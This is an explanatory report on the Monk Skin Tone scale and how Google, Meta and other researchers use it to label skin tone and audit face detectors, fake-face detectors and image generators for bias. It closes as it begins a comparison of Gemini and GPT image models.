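# Use of the Monk Skin Tone scale in AI fairness datasets and research outside Google

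## What the Monk scale is and why researchers wanted an alternative to Fitzpatrick

The Monk Skin Tone scale (MST) is a set of ten reference skin colours, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies how skin tone affects people's lives, devised it in 2019, and Google released it publicly in May 2022. Someone using the scale looks at a person, usually in a photograph, and picks the closest reference colour. This records apparent skin tone, meaning the tone an observer assigns, which may differ from what an instrument measures or what people report about themselves. Researchers use these labels to count who appears in an image dataset and to check whether software that analyses faces makes more mistakes on some skin tones than on others. The older tool for this work is the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that a dermatologist drew up to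 describe how skin reacts to sunlight.

Sources give different release dates for the scale. Google announced it at I/O, its developer conference, in posts that included *A closer look at the research*. Manning's *How Google is Reducing AI Bias with Skin Tone Inclusive Technology* dates the announcement to 11 May 2022, and Axios reported it a day later in *Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model* (2022). *Consensus and subjectivity of skin tone annotation for ML fairness*, a Google blog post by Schumann and Olanubi (2023), also gives 2022 as the release year. Summaries that give 2023 are using the year of the white paper in which Monk described the scale. *Lives saved by sociologist’s fix for skin tone bias*, a 2026 Harvard article by Simon, says Google adopted the scale in 2020. That may refer to early contact between Monk and the company, which began some years before the launch according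 to the Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022).

### Ten colours as numbers

Monk chose the colours after fieldwork in the United States and Brazil on skin tone and colorism, which is discrimination by shade. He told Simon that he stopped at ten because people cannot use a longer scale consistently by eye. Google's researchers also thought raters could hardly apply a 40-shade palette to photographs reliably.

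Google publishes each tone as a digital colour with coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space whose three axes run from dark to light (L*), green to red (a*) and blue to yellow (b*). Its designers built CIELAB so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. Skin researchers often reduce the coordinates to one number, the Individual Typology Angle (ITA). The research paper behind Google's 2023 post, by Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, gives the formula as

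ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Tone 6 has an L* of 55.1 and a b* of 26.7, so its ITA is arctan((55.1 − 50) / 26.7), or 10.8 degrees. Light skin has a high angle, and the angle is negative when L* is below 50. The formula doesn't include redness (a*), so two skins that differ only in redness get the same ITA.

The table below lists the coordinates that Cheng took from Google's site for *Monastic Color Reproduction* (2024), and the ITA calculated from them.

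| Tone | L* | a* | b* | Red, green, blue | ITA (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 246, 237, 228 | 83 |
| 2 | 92.3 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 243, 231, 219 | 80 |
| 3 | 93.1 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 247, 234, 208 | 72 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 0.5 | 17.7 | 234, 218, 186 | 65 |
| 5 | 77.9 | 3.5 | 23.1 | 215, 189, 150 | 50 |
| 6 | 55.1 | 7.8 | 26.7 | 160, 126, 86 | 11 |
| 7 | 42.5 | 12.3 | 20.5 | 130, 92, 67 | −20 |
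| 8 | 30.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 96, 65, 52 | −55 |
| 9 | 21.1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 58, 49, 42 | −78 |
| 10 | 14.6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 41, 36, 32 | −84 |

The steps between tones are very uneven. Cheng, who works at the US Food and Drug Administration, calculated a CIELAB distance of 2.7 between tones 1 and 2 and of 23.4 between tones 5 and 6. Tone 3 is slightly lighter than tone 2 and otherwise differs only in being more yellow. Tone 1 is nearly as light as the white tile used to calibrate colour instruments, and tone 10 is darker than the black-out tape in a darkroom. When Cheng plotted the scale against 3,840 instrument readings of real skin, the readings clustered around the middle, and Cheng judged the fit poor. However, the readings came from Caucasian, Chinese, Kurdish and Thai participants, so they are a poor test of the darkest tones.

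This unevenness matters for every agreement figure that researchers report in tones, because two labellers who are "one tone apart" may have chosen almost the same colour at the light end of the scale, or very different colours in the middle.

Google also offers the tones as shaded spheres, which it calls orbs. Cheng examined 8,000 pixels of the orb for tone 1 and found 1,075 distinct colours, which together would match flat references from tone 1 to tone 6. Labellers who use orbs are therefore not working from quite the same standard as those who use flat patches.

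Printed copies of the scale can have the wrong colours. Google lists red, green and blue values without naming their colour space. Cheng confirmed that they are sRGB, the common standard for screens, and a printer that receives them without correction will usually produce different colours. Cheng tested a laser printer costing more than $3,000 with ordinary copy paper. Its tones 3 and 4 were both closer to the reference for tone 2 than to their own, and its tone 10 was closer to tone 9. After Cheng's software searched for corrected values, a consumer inkjet on glossy paper printed all ten patches closer to their own references than to any other. On matte paper, the same inkjet failed to match tone 10. Anyone labelling from a printed card needs to measure its colours first, and again as the ink and paper age.

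Google released the scale free for anyone to use in "research and product development". A credit line in Cosmetics & Toiletries' *How the Monk Scale Can Transform Dermatology and Skin Tone Matching* lists the licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY 4.0), which permits copying and adaptation, including for profit, if the source is credited. Meta became the first large adopter outside Google with its video dataset Casual Conversations v2.

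### How a sunburn questionnaire became a colour chart

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, introduced his skin types in 1975 to help doctors set doses of ultraviolet A light for treating skin disease. He designed the original four types for white patients, and a 1988 revision added types V and VI for darker skin. Doctors assign a type in person or base it on the patient's answers to questions about burning and tanning. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) used a one-question version in which type I "always burns, never tans" and type III "sometimes" burns and slowly tans to light brown. The descriptions say little about skin colour itself, though type VI is "deeply pigmented".

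Doctors had already extended the Fitzpatrick types to describe skin colour. *Investigating the relationship between skin color, ethnicity and the Fitzpatrick skin scale* (2025) reports that about half of dermatologists use them this way and that a third conflate them with race or ethnicity. Computer vision researchers took them up in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a face. A dermatologist sorted the photographs by Fitzpatrick type, and the software did worse on darker-skinned women. Howard and colleagues identify this as the first use of the types as a proxy for lighter and darker skin in evaluating an algorithm. Studies of face recognition and of pedestrian detection for self-driving cars followed, and other researchers proposed the types as a standard way to document a machine-learning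 model's performance.

In most of this work, raters looked at a photograph and chose a number from one to six, and nobody asked the people pictured about sunburn. Vemury, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security and a co-author of Howard's, objects that computer vision researchers have confused any six-point rating from light to dark with the Fitzpatrick scale. Pangelinan (2024), in *The CHROMA FIT Dataset*, raises the same problem with face datasets that have Fitzpatrick labels, and mentions several groups that switched to their own six-tone scales because of it. Schumann and colleagues raise a separate complaint about coverage, citing a study in which the standard Fitzpatrick definitions could classify only 42% of an ethnically diverse group of participants.

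Howard and colleagues tested Fitzpatrick types under conditions that should have favoured them. At a government-affiliated biometrics laboratory in Maryland, 345 people (181 Black and 164 White) reported their own type on a paper survey. Staff also measured the skin colour on both sides of each person's face with a colorimeter, which takes direct readings under controlled light. The rank correlation with measured lightness (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one) was 0.51 for Fitzpatrick type and 0.68 for self-reported race. Within each racial group, the correlation for Fitzpatrick type fell to 0.23, so most of the overall association arose because Black and White participants tended to choose different types. Fitzpatrick type alone explained 48% of the variation in lightness, race alone explained 72%, and the two together explained 77%.

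Howard and colleagues concluded: "Don't use this measure to evaluate computer vision applications". The sample had only two racial groups, which makes race look like a better predictor than it is, and nobody removed make-up before the readings. These limitations don't justify using the Fitzpatrick types, which tracked lightness poorly within both groups.

The same experiment suggests that changing the scale may not be enough if skin tone is still labelled from photographs. Howard and colleagues calculated skin lightness from pictures of these participants, taken in one room under standard office lighting but with various cameras and on various dates. A single person's calculated lightness varied by 38 or 39 units between pictures, about three times the gap between the averages for the two groups. The correlation with the colorimeter readings was 0.45, and it rose to 0.92 with one camera and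 a correction for a grey background.

To see how such noise affects an audit, they generated artificial face-matching scores that depended on age, gender and measured lightness but not on race, then used a standard statistical procedure to select the factors that mattered. With the colorimeter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97.2% of runs and wrongly selected race in 16.5%. With lightness taken from the uncontrolled pictures, it selected race in 99.6% of runs and lightness in only 29.2%. An auditor with poor skin tone data could thus blame race for a failure that depends on how dark or light a face appears to the camera. The Monk scale replaces the sunburn questions with colours, which addresses the complaint about what Fitzpatrick types measure, but it doesn't remove the errors that cameras introduce. Researchers tested only later how well Monk labels agree with colorimeter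 readings.

### Whether people find themselves on the scale

The first published case for the Monk scale was based on how inclusive people found it. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about the six Fitzpatrick types, the ten Monk tones and the 40 shades of Fenty Beauty, Rihanna's make-up brand. Respondents found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two, and the difference was greatest among people with darker skin, people of colour and women. The survey found no statistically meaningful difference between the Monk and Fenty scales in how well people felt represented.

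That result is useful because ten tones are much easier to label with than forty. It doesn't prove that the two scales are equivalent, since a survey can miss a real difference. Respondents also judged whether they could see their own skin on a chart, which doesn't show whether a stranger looking at their photograph would pick the same patch. The survey also wasn't independent, because Monk wrote the study with Google researchers, including Courtney Heldreth, a social psychologist, and X Eyee, a product manager at the time of the launch.

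### The example set for training labellers

In another study by Google researchers and Monk, Schumann and colleagues examined whether strangers pick the same patch. They released the Monk Skin Tone Examples (MST-E), a set of 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people who together span all ten tones. TONL, a stock photography company, supplied the models. Photographers captured each person within four hours, so that no one could tan between shots, and varied pose, expression and lighting. Monk gave each person a final tone and picked the "golden" image that showed it best. The researchers then paired each golden image with a "challenging" one in different light. The terms allow research, model evaluation and the training of human labellers, but forbid training machine-learning models on the images.

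Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States labelled the golden images, then the challenging ones about a week later, with other pictures mixed in so that they would not remember their answers. Schumann and colleagues had considered using dermatologists, but those in a pilot tried to judge the skin under people's clothes. The median label from the photographers in India was within one tone of Monk's for 88.9% of images, compared with 83.4% for those in the United States. The two groups sometimes disagreed, and one subject looked like tones 3 to 5 to the photographers in India but 5 to 7 to those in the United States.

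A larger trial used trained labellers without special expertise in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, with five from each region labelling each image. Labellers within a region agreed closely. The intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when disagreements between labellers are small compared with the differences between the people they label, was between 0.86 and 0.94 across all the images of a subject. High values are easier to reach when the people are chosen to cover the whole scale, but the correlation was still between 0.875 and 0.91 on 86,809 faces from Open Images, a public collection of everyday photographs that skews heavily towards lighter skin.

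In both image sets, labels differed between regions by more than chance would explain. Schumann and colleagues took this as a sign that people in different places have different ideas of what each tone covers. When they pooled all 25 labels per image, the median fell within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 subjects, but it was still 0.78 of a tone away on average, in both good and poor light. The trial shows that people can be trained to apply the scale roughly as its inventor does. It used Monk's own judgment as the standard and did not measure anyone's skin.

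They advise other teams to collect at least ten labels per image, two from each of five regions, rather than the usual three in total. They also suggest hiring labellers from the region where a system will be used, if the developers know it. They hypothesize that local people judge local faces with better context, but they did not test this.

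## How human labellers apply the scale in Meta's datasets

Meta has applied the scale to far more people than the 19 in Google's example set. In March 2023 it released Casual Conversations v2, a set of 26,467 videos in which 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam talk to a camera or read aloud from Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*. Researchers can run speech or vision software on the videos and compare its errors between groups of people. In August 2023 Meta released a second dataset, FACET, which covers about 50,000 people in photographs.

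### Two scales in Casual Conversations v2

The first Casual Conversations dataset, described in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), contains recordings of 3,011 people in the United States, with skin tone labelled only on the Fitzpatrick scale. Its creators acknowledged that this scale works less well for people with darker skin. In *Casual Conversations v2*, Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues (2022) drew up the categories for the second version. They let participants state their own age and gender, left skin tone to labellers, and excluded race and ethnicity.

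Meta labelled skin tone on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. According to Meta's *Introducing Casual Conversations v2* (2023), the Fitzpatrick labels allow comparison with earlier studies, and the Monk labels provide a more inclusive measure. Meta also thanked Ellis Monk for his contributions.

Labellers rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high. In *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset*, Porgali, Albiero and colleagues (2023) report medium or high confidence for more than 90% of the labels on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. Their sample record is for a 22-year-old in Mexico labelled Fitzpatrick type III and Monk tone 5, both with medium confidence. They report "some correlation" between the two scales, without giving a coefficient, and a wider spread of people on the Monk scale. A scale with ten categories will usually spread people more widely than one with six,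 so the wider spread doesn't show that the labellers could distinguish more shades.

The paper leaves out most of what a user would need to judge the labels. Porgali and colleagues don't report how many labellers judged each participant, where those labellers lived or how often they agreed. Meta says only that it trained the labellers with detailed guidelines and that other people checked the labels. High confidence doesn't show that labellers agreed, because two labellers can each be sure of a different tone. The dataset also has only one skin tone label per participant, although the average participant recorded almost five videos, so a user can't check whether labellers would have given the same person a different tone in another video. Porgali and colleagues didn't test any models, so the paper contains no fairness results.

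Developers may use the dataset's videos to train some kinds of model. Porgali and colleagues allow training in general and forbid it only with certain labels, namely age, gender, disability, and physical adornments and attributes. The licence summary in Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) permits training "for certain categories (without using provided annotations)". Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the restriction in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, where they write that the licence prohibits training.

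It is less clear whether the Monk labels can be used for training. Porgali and colleagues don't list skin tone among the forbidden labels, but the words "without using provided annotations" in their summary appear to rule out training on it. Another line of the summary allows training on "certain labels" and refers readers to the full licence, which anyone who wants to train a skin tone classifier on the Monk labels should check first. Testing a finished model against the labels is clearly allowed.

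Matias and colleagues, who work in Brazil, used the dataset in this permitted way. They compared software's predictions of Monk tones with the labels in Casual Conversations v2, FACET and Google's example set. This tests how well software reproduces human labels, not whether a product fails more often on darker skin. They also found that Monk datasets have few people at several tones, particularly 1 and 6 to 10, so an auditor would have the least evidence about the darker half of the scale.

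### Ranges of tones in FACET

Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) used only the Monk scale in *FACET*, rejecting Fitzpatrick types partly because they vary too little among darker skin tones. The dataset's 31,702 photographs come from Segment Anything 1 Billion, a large Meta image collection, and show 49,551 people in 52 roles such as nurse, guitarist and skateboarder. The dataset is for testing only, and its terms forbid training on the labels.

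Labellers first discarded photographs without suitable people and drew a box around each person who remained. In a separate task, three labellers then judged each person's skin tone. Gustafson and colleagues wanted several opinions because a labeller's own skin tone can affect how they see other people's. Each labeller could choose at least two neighbouring tones, mark the tone as impossible to determine, or do both. The published record gives the number of times labellers chose each tone.

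If one labeller chooses tones 3 and 4, another chooses 4 and 5, and a third chooses 5 and 6, the record shows one vote for tone 3, two each for tones 4 and 5, and one for tone 6. The person then counts under all four tones. It is common for a person to count under several tones. Adding up the people listed under each tone gives about 134,000 entries for 49,551 people, or an average of 2.7 tones each. That average includes people whose tone nobody could determine.

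This method records doubt that a single label would hide, but the published counts don't show whether one labeller was unsure or two leaned in opposite directions. For example, tones 3 to 6 could receive one, three, three and one votes because one labeller chose all four tones and the other two each chose 4 and 5. The same counts would appear if one labeller chose 3 to 5, another chose 4 to 6, and the third chose 4 and 5.

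The labellers came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan. The vote counts aren't broken down by country, so users can't look for regional differences like those that Schumann and colleagues found. The training may also have removed some of these differences. Labellers qualified by matching answers that Gustafson's team had prepared, and pass rates varied between regions. If people in one country really see a tone differently, their answers would have counted as mistakes.

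Gustafson and colleagues also completed a standard questionnaire about their labelling. Asked about patterns of disagreement, they discussed badly drawn boxes but not skin tone. They collected three labels per person, well below the ten that Schumann and colleagues recommend. Labellers for *Skin Tone in the Wild* agreed exactly on 38.8% of people and within one tone on 88%, which is a rough guide to what three labellers might achieve.

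### What FACET found about person detection

Gustafson and colleagues used the labels to test Faster R-CNN, a widely used program that finds objects in a photograph and draws boxes around them. They compared its boxes with the ones people had drawn, measuring overlap as the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A person counts as found if the overlap is at least 0.5 at the looser threshold, or at least 0.75 at the stricter one. Recall is the percentage of people found.

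The table gives recall for each tone, along with the stricter results for DETR, a detector with a different design.

| Monk tone | People (share of dataset) | Faster R-CNN, 0.5 | Faster R-CNN, 0.75 | DETR, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 (10%) | 98.4 | 85.0 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 20,000 (41%) | 98.3 | 84.0 | 92.1 |
| 3 | 26,000 (53%) | 98.3 | 83.5 | 91.6 |
| 4 | 27,000 (54%) | 98.1 | 83.0 | 91.3 |
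| 5 | 22,000 (44%) | 98.2 | 82.6 | 91.2 |
| 6 | 16,000 (33%) | 98.3 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| 7 | 9,000 (18%) | 98.2 | 82.2 | 91.1 |
| 8 | 5,000 (10%) | 98.0 | 82.5 | 91.5 |
| 9 | 3,000 (6%) | 97.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 (3%) | 96.5 | 80.4 | 90.1 |

At least some of the labels were "unknown" for 37% of people. Because the numbers of people are rounded, 1,000 people can make up 3% of the dataset.

FACET measures unfairness as a difference in recall:

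disparity = recall for group 1 − recall for group 2

A positive result means the model does better on group 1, a negative result means it does better on group 2, and zero means equal performance. (The paper misprints this zero as 1.) With tone 1 as group 1 and tone 10 as group 2, the disparity is 4.6 points at the stricter threshold (85.0 − 80.4) and 1.9 points at the looser one (98.4 − 96.5).

Faster R-CNN's disparity was smaller in percentage points at the looser threshold but larger in relative terms, so it may be no less serious. At that threshold, the model missed 1.6% of people at tone 1 and 3.5% at tone 10, more than twice the rate. At the stricter threshold, it missed 15.0% and 19.6%, about a third more. DETR made fewer mistakes overall but still had a disparity of 3.2 points at the stricter threshold.

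It is unclear how much of this is due to skin colour. Recall at the stricter threshold drops by one point between tones 1 and 2, which are nearly identical, but by only 0.1 points between tones 5 and 6, which are far apart in colour. If colour alone caused the errors, one would expect the larger drop between tones 5 and 6. Lighting is one possible explanation, because someone in dim light looks darker and may also be harder to detect. FACET has lighting labels, but these figures aren't adjusted for lighting.

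The overlapping groups also blur differences between neighbouring tones. If a detector finds 90% of the people labelled both 5 and 6 but only 70% of those labelled both 6 and 7, and the two sets are equally large, recall is 90% for tone 5, 80% for tone 6 and 70% for tone 7. A sudden drop of 20 points then looks like a gradual decline. This averaging would largely preserve a steady decline across the whole scale, so the overall trend in the table is more reliable than the difference between any two neighbouring tones.

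The effect is greatest at the ends of the scale. A labeller who chooses tone 10 must also choose tone 9, so everyone in the tone 10 group is also in the tone 9 group. Based on the rounded counts, people in the tone 10 group make up roughly 40% to 55% of the tone 9 group. Removing them would raise the tone 9 group's recall from 81.1 to between 81.5 and 82, and its gap with tone 10 would grow from 0.7 points to more than 1 point.

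Some gaps in recall between skin tones are hard to interpret because few people are labelled with the darkest tones. With about 1,300 people at tone 10, recall near 80% has a standard error of roughly 1.1 points, even if every person counts as an independent case. The 4.6-point disparity between tones 1 and 10 is several times larger than that, but the gap between tones 9 and 10 could be chance. Audits of particular roles rely on even fewer people. Of the 4,609 people in the role "lawman", only 166 count under tone 9 and 74 under tone 10. In their tests of image classifiers, Gustafson and colleagues compared two groups only if each had at least 50 examples.

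### The results by hair type

To see whether hair affected the results, Gustafson and colleagues compared people at tones 1 to 3 with people at tones 8 to 10. The table gives the disparity for each hair type. A positive number means Faster R-CNN did better on lighter skin.

| Hair type | People in FACET | Disparity at 0.5 | Disparity at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | about 1,000 | 2.3 | 10.3 |
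| Dreadlocks | 296 | −0.2 | 9.1 |
| Coily | 458 | −0.3 | 6.4 |
| Curly | 761 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| Wavy | about 9,000 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Straight | about 19,000 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

At the stricter threshold, the program did better on lighter skin for every hair type except straight. At the looser threshold, it did better on darker skin for every type except bald. So in most of these groups, it found darker-skinned people at least as often but drew less accurate boxes around them. Since recall at the looser threshold is still lower for dark skin overall, the shortfall must come mostly from bald people and the 45% of people whose hair type labellers couldn't determine.

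Gustafson and colleagues highlight what they describe as a 50-fold increase in disparity between the two thresholds for people with dreadlocks. That ratio means little, because it compares a tiny advantage for darker skin with a large advantage for lighter skin. The program's recall for darker-skinned people with dreadlocks was 85.7, its highest for any hair type among darker-skinned people, so the large gap doesn't show that it did unusually badly on them. Recall for lighter-skinned people with dreadlocks was 94.8, seven points above the next-best group, but that figure may be a fluke because the whole category has only 296 people. The gaps for bald people and people with coily hair are better evidence of a problem, though those groups are also small.

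### What changes labellers' answers

Neither Meta team tested whether a different labelling procedure would have produced different labels. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) ran such an experiment in *Skin Deep*, after reviewing 50 computer vision papers that labelled skin tone. Only nine of those papers described the procedure in detail, analysed the labellers' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone.

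For their experiment, Barrett and colleagues recruited 165 people in the United States, 78% of whom were White. Each person rated six images from a pool of 12 portraits and 11 medical photographs of skin with little or no face visible. Some people saw the Fitzpatrick scale and others the Monk scale, and the colours ran either from light to dark or from dark to light. With the two kinds of image, this made eight versions of the task. People marked the lightest and darkest plausible tones on a continuous line above the colours instead of picking a patch. The researchers could then separate each person's uncertainty, measured by the width of their range, from disagreement between people, measured by the variation in their marks, which FACET's counts combine.

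Only the kind of image had a significant effect on disagreement, with people agreeing more about portraits than about skin without a face. Neither the choice of scale nor the order of its colours made a detectable difference. People were less uncertain, giving narrower ranges, when the colours ran from dark to light (p = 0.029), except when they used the Fitzpatrick scale with medical photographs. The choice of scale affected uncertainty only in combination with the kind of image. Participants' own skin tone had no significant effect on their ratings, but few had dark skin, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

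These results are a limited guide to Meta's datasets. The sample of images was small, and an effect that fails to reach significance may still exist. The line also spaced the Monk tones evenly, although the colour differences between them are very uneven. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that labellers will agree more just because a dataset uses the Monk scale. The case for using it in Casual Conversations v2 and FACET has to be based on its better coverage of darker skin.

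Participants in Casual Conversations v2 talk to a camera, so labellers could usually see a face and probably agreed fairly well. But Barrett and colleagues suspect that seeing a face helps labellers agree partly because they use clues about race and ethnicity. If so, labellers may agree because they share assumptions about what colour a person of a given race should be. Meta excluded race from the dataset, but labellers' assumptions about it could still have influenced the skin tone labels.

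FACET's photographs vary much more in how much of a person they show, and agreement between labellers probably varies as a result. FACET also records whether the face is visible, so users can partly check this by comparing how widely the votes spread for people with and without a visible face. They could also repeat an audit using only the tones that at least two labellers chose for each person. This would reduce the overlap between groups but leave even fewer people at tones 9 and 10.

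Scale order could matter more for FACET than for a dataset with single labels, because a FACET labeller who is less sure can choose more tones, and the person pictured then counts in more groups. If FACET's labellers had seen the colours from dark to light, they might have chosen narrower ranges, and some people would have dropped out of the groups at the edges of their range. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the effect of scale order may have come from their own tool, which asked for the lower end of the range first, so the effect would need testing with FACET's instructions.

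## How software assigns Monk tones in audits of faces and image generators

Labelling a million faces by hand is slow and expensive, so some researchers use software to assign the Monk tones. A common method is nearest-tone mapping, in which a program measures the colour of the skin pixels and picks the Monk tone whose reference colour is closest. The method is cheap and consistent, but it measures the colour in the photograph, which depends on the lighting as well as the skin.

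### Nearest-tone mapping step by step

Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Face*, used this method on about 1.6 million faces, three-quarters of them fake. They built the dataset to test detectors, which are programs that judge whether a face is real or AI-generated. For each image, their software does the following:

1. It finds the face and crops the image around it.
2. It locates landmarks on the face and uses them to keep only skin, leaving out areas such as the eyes and mouth.
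3. It sorts the skin pixels into three clusters of similar colour.
4. It takes the central colour of the largest cluster.
5. It calculates the distance from that colour to each of the ten Monk reference colours and assigns the nearest tone.

The distance uses the red, green and blue values (R, G, B) of the skin and of the reference tone t:

distance = √((R − Rₜ)² + (G − Gₜ)² + (B − Bₜ)²)

Using the largest cluster keeps small highlights and shadows out of the result, but it doesn't correct for a face that is too bright or too dark overall. Suppose the largest cluster has the values 180, 145 and 110. The table shows what happens if the same face appears in a brighter or darker photograph.

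| Pixel values | Red, green, blue | Distance to tone 5 | Distance to tone 6 | Distance to tone 7 | Assigned tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 216, 174, 132 | 23 | 87 | 135 | 5 |
| Original | 180, 145, 110 | 69 | 37 | 85 | 6 |
| 30% lower | 126, 102, 77 | 144 | 43 | 15 | 7 |

The brightest and darkest versions differ by about 29 units of CIELAB lightness. Howard and colleagues found that one person's calculated lightness could vary more than that between pictures, by 38 or 39 units.

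The scale's uneven spacing makes the lightest tones even less stable. The reference colours for tones 1 and 2 are only 11 units apart in RGB, while those for tones 5 and 6 are 105 apart. If every pixel value falls by 10%, the reference colour for tone 1 becomes closest to tone 4, but those for tones 5 and 6 keep their labels.

This may partly explain why 66% of the faces in AI-Face have tone 5 or 6 and less than 1% have tones 1 to 3. In FACET, which human labellers annotated, 41% of people count under tone 2 and 53% under tone 3. The two datasets contain different pictures, and people in FACET can count under several tones, but the gap is so large that the software and the labellers are probably applying the scale differently. This software can't allow for dim light as a labeller can, and skin in an ordinary photograph rarely has pixel values as high as those of the lightest reference colours,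 which are close to white.

Lin and colleagues didn't check the skin tones against human judgment, though three people checked samples of the gender and age labels. The team also tested its detectors on Casual Conversations v2, which has human Monk labels, but reported those results by gender.

### What AI-Face found about fake-face detectors

Lin and colleagues trained 12 detectors on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. The detectors were 94% to 96% accurate overall but flagged 11% to 20% of real faces as fake.

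One of the fairness measures, maximum equalized odds, compares groups' error rates on real and fake faces separately and takes the largest difference. For skin tone, this gap ranged from 2.6 percentage points for the detector UnivFD to 19.9 for F3Net. Differences in overall accuracy were much smaller, from 0.9 to 4.4 points. Because most of the images are fake, groups can have similar overall accuracy even when a detector mislabels real faces as fake much more often in one group than another. The equalized-odds gap was 3 to 6 points for gender and 5 to 48 for age, and for most detectors it was larger for age than for skin tone.

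To study skin tone and gender together, Lin and colleagues called tones 1 to 3 light, 4 to 6 medium and 7 to 10 dark, a grouping they took from Wikipedia. Detectors more often mistook real faces in the light group for fakes. Lin and colleagues suggest this happened because the training data contained few such faces.

Another possible explanation is that many images in this group are overexposed, since a face needs nearly white pixels to get a tone from 1 to 3. Overexposure could itself make a photograph look artificial. Separating the two explanations would require comparing faces with similar exposure. Most light-skinned people probably ended up in the medium group, so the result doesn't show that detectors treat light-skinned people in general worse.

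### Testing software against human labels

Matias and colleagues provide a better test of automatic labelling. Their dataset, Skin Tone in the Wild, has 42,313 images of 3,564 people, drawn from existing face collections. One main annotator gave each person a single Monk tone by comparing their pictures with Google's examples. Two others labelled 1,000 of the same people, 100 at each tone. Exact agreement between annotators was only 38.8% (88% within one tone), so even a good program can't be expected to match one person's labels exactly.

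Matias and colleagues tested stone, an existing pixel-based tool, and SkinToneNet, a neural network they trained on their own labels. The table shows the percentage of labels each tool matched exactly and within one tone.

| Test set | stone, exact | stone, within one | SkinToneNet, exact | SkinToneNet, within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin Tone in the Wild | 12 | 28 | 43 | 87 |
| Google's example set | 14 | 45 | 40 | 86 |
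| Google's "golden" images | 20 | 43 | 64 | 100 |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 14 | not usable | 26 | 71 |
| FACET | 6 | 22 | 27 | 70 |
| Random guessing | 10 | 28 | 10 | 28 |

(For stone on Casual Conversations v2, the paper gives 7% within one tone, which is impossible when 14% match exactly.)

The pixel-based tool stone did about as well as random guessing on Skin Tone in the Wild, which shows that this kind of tool can fail badly on everyday photographs. Lin and colleagues used different software, so the result doesn't give an error rate for AI-Face.

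SkinToneNet did much better, although FACET's concentration of mid-range tones makes a high score there easier to get. Tones 3 to 5 account for about 56% of FACET's tone entries, so a program that always answered "tone 4" would be within one tone of a randomly chosen entry about 56% of the time. SkinToneNet scored 70%.

Such software can look far more accurate than it is when pictures of the same person appear in both the training and test sets. When Matias and colleagues allowed this overlap, SkinToneNet's balanced accuracy, which gives every tone equal weight, was 91%. It fell to 36% on people who were not in the training data. The network had apparently learned to recognize individuals instead of classifying their skin tone. The results in the table come from a version trained and tested on different people.

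SkinToneNet's score within one tone, again weighting tones equally, was also higher with the whole photograph (90%) than with the skin alone (76%). Matias and colleagues think the surroundings help the network allow for lighting. They also mapped the image areas that influenced its classifications, and these areas were mostly on the face and nearby skin.

However, facial features can also be clues to race, and the maps don't rule out that the network uses them. The network may also use the source of a photograph. Most of the people at tones 7 to 10 came from two collections, CASIA Face Africa and FairFace, so the network could have learned to associate a collection's style with dark skin. That would help on Skin Tone in the Wild but not on FACET, and might explain part of the drop between them.

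Matias and colleagues used SkinToneNet to audit popular face datasets, including CelebA, VGGFace2 and FairFace. They found that the datasets skew towards lighter skin, with few people at tone 1 or at tones 6 to 10. The broad skew is believable, because most of the network's mistakes are between neighbouring tones and human labels in FACET show a similar pattern. The exact share at each tone is much less reliable. If 100 of a dataset's 10,000 faces are at tone 9, wrongly assigning 1% of the others to that tone would nearly double the count. CelebA and FairFace supplied some of the training images, so the network may be more accurate on them than on the other datasets.

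Matias and colleagues compare each dataset with an ideal in which 10% of people fall at each tone. Few datasets of real people could meet that target at tone 1, because its reference colour is nearly white.

### Early audits of image generators

Audits of image generators rely entirely on the pictures, because the people shown don't exist and their skin can't be measured. For *DALL-EVAL*, an early audit of this kind, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) gave three generators prompts for 83 professions, such as "a person who works as a nurse". Their software estimated the lighting in each picture and removed its effect from the skin colour. It then calculated the ITA and chose the closest Monk tone.

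The average Monk tone was between 5.1 and 5.2 for each of the image generators minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion. Cho and colleagues concluded that the generators underrepresented both very light and very dark skin.

The spacing of the scale makes an average near 5 a misleading sign of medium skin. The reference colours for tones 4, 5 and 6 have ITAs of about 65, 50 and 11 degrees, so skin between roughly 31 and 57 degrees is closest to tone 5. A common rule counts everything above 28 degrees as light. Many images at tone 5 could therefore show people whom most viewers would call light-skinned.

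### Gemini and GPT compared

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested the January 2026 versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each model generated 400 photorealistic images for each of four prompts ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone"), 3,200 in total.

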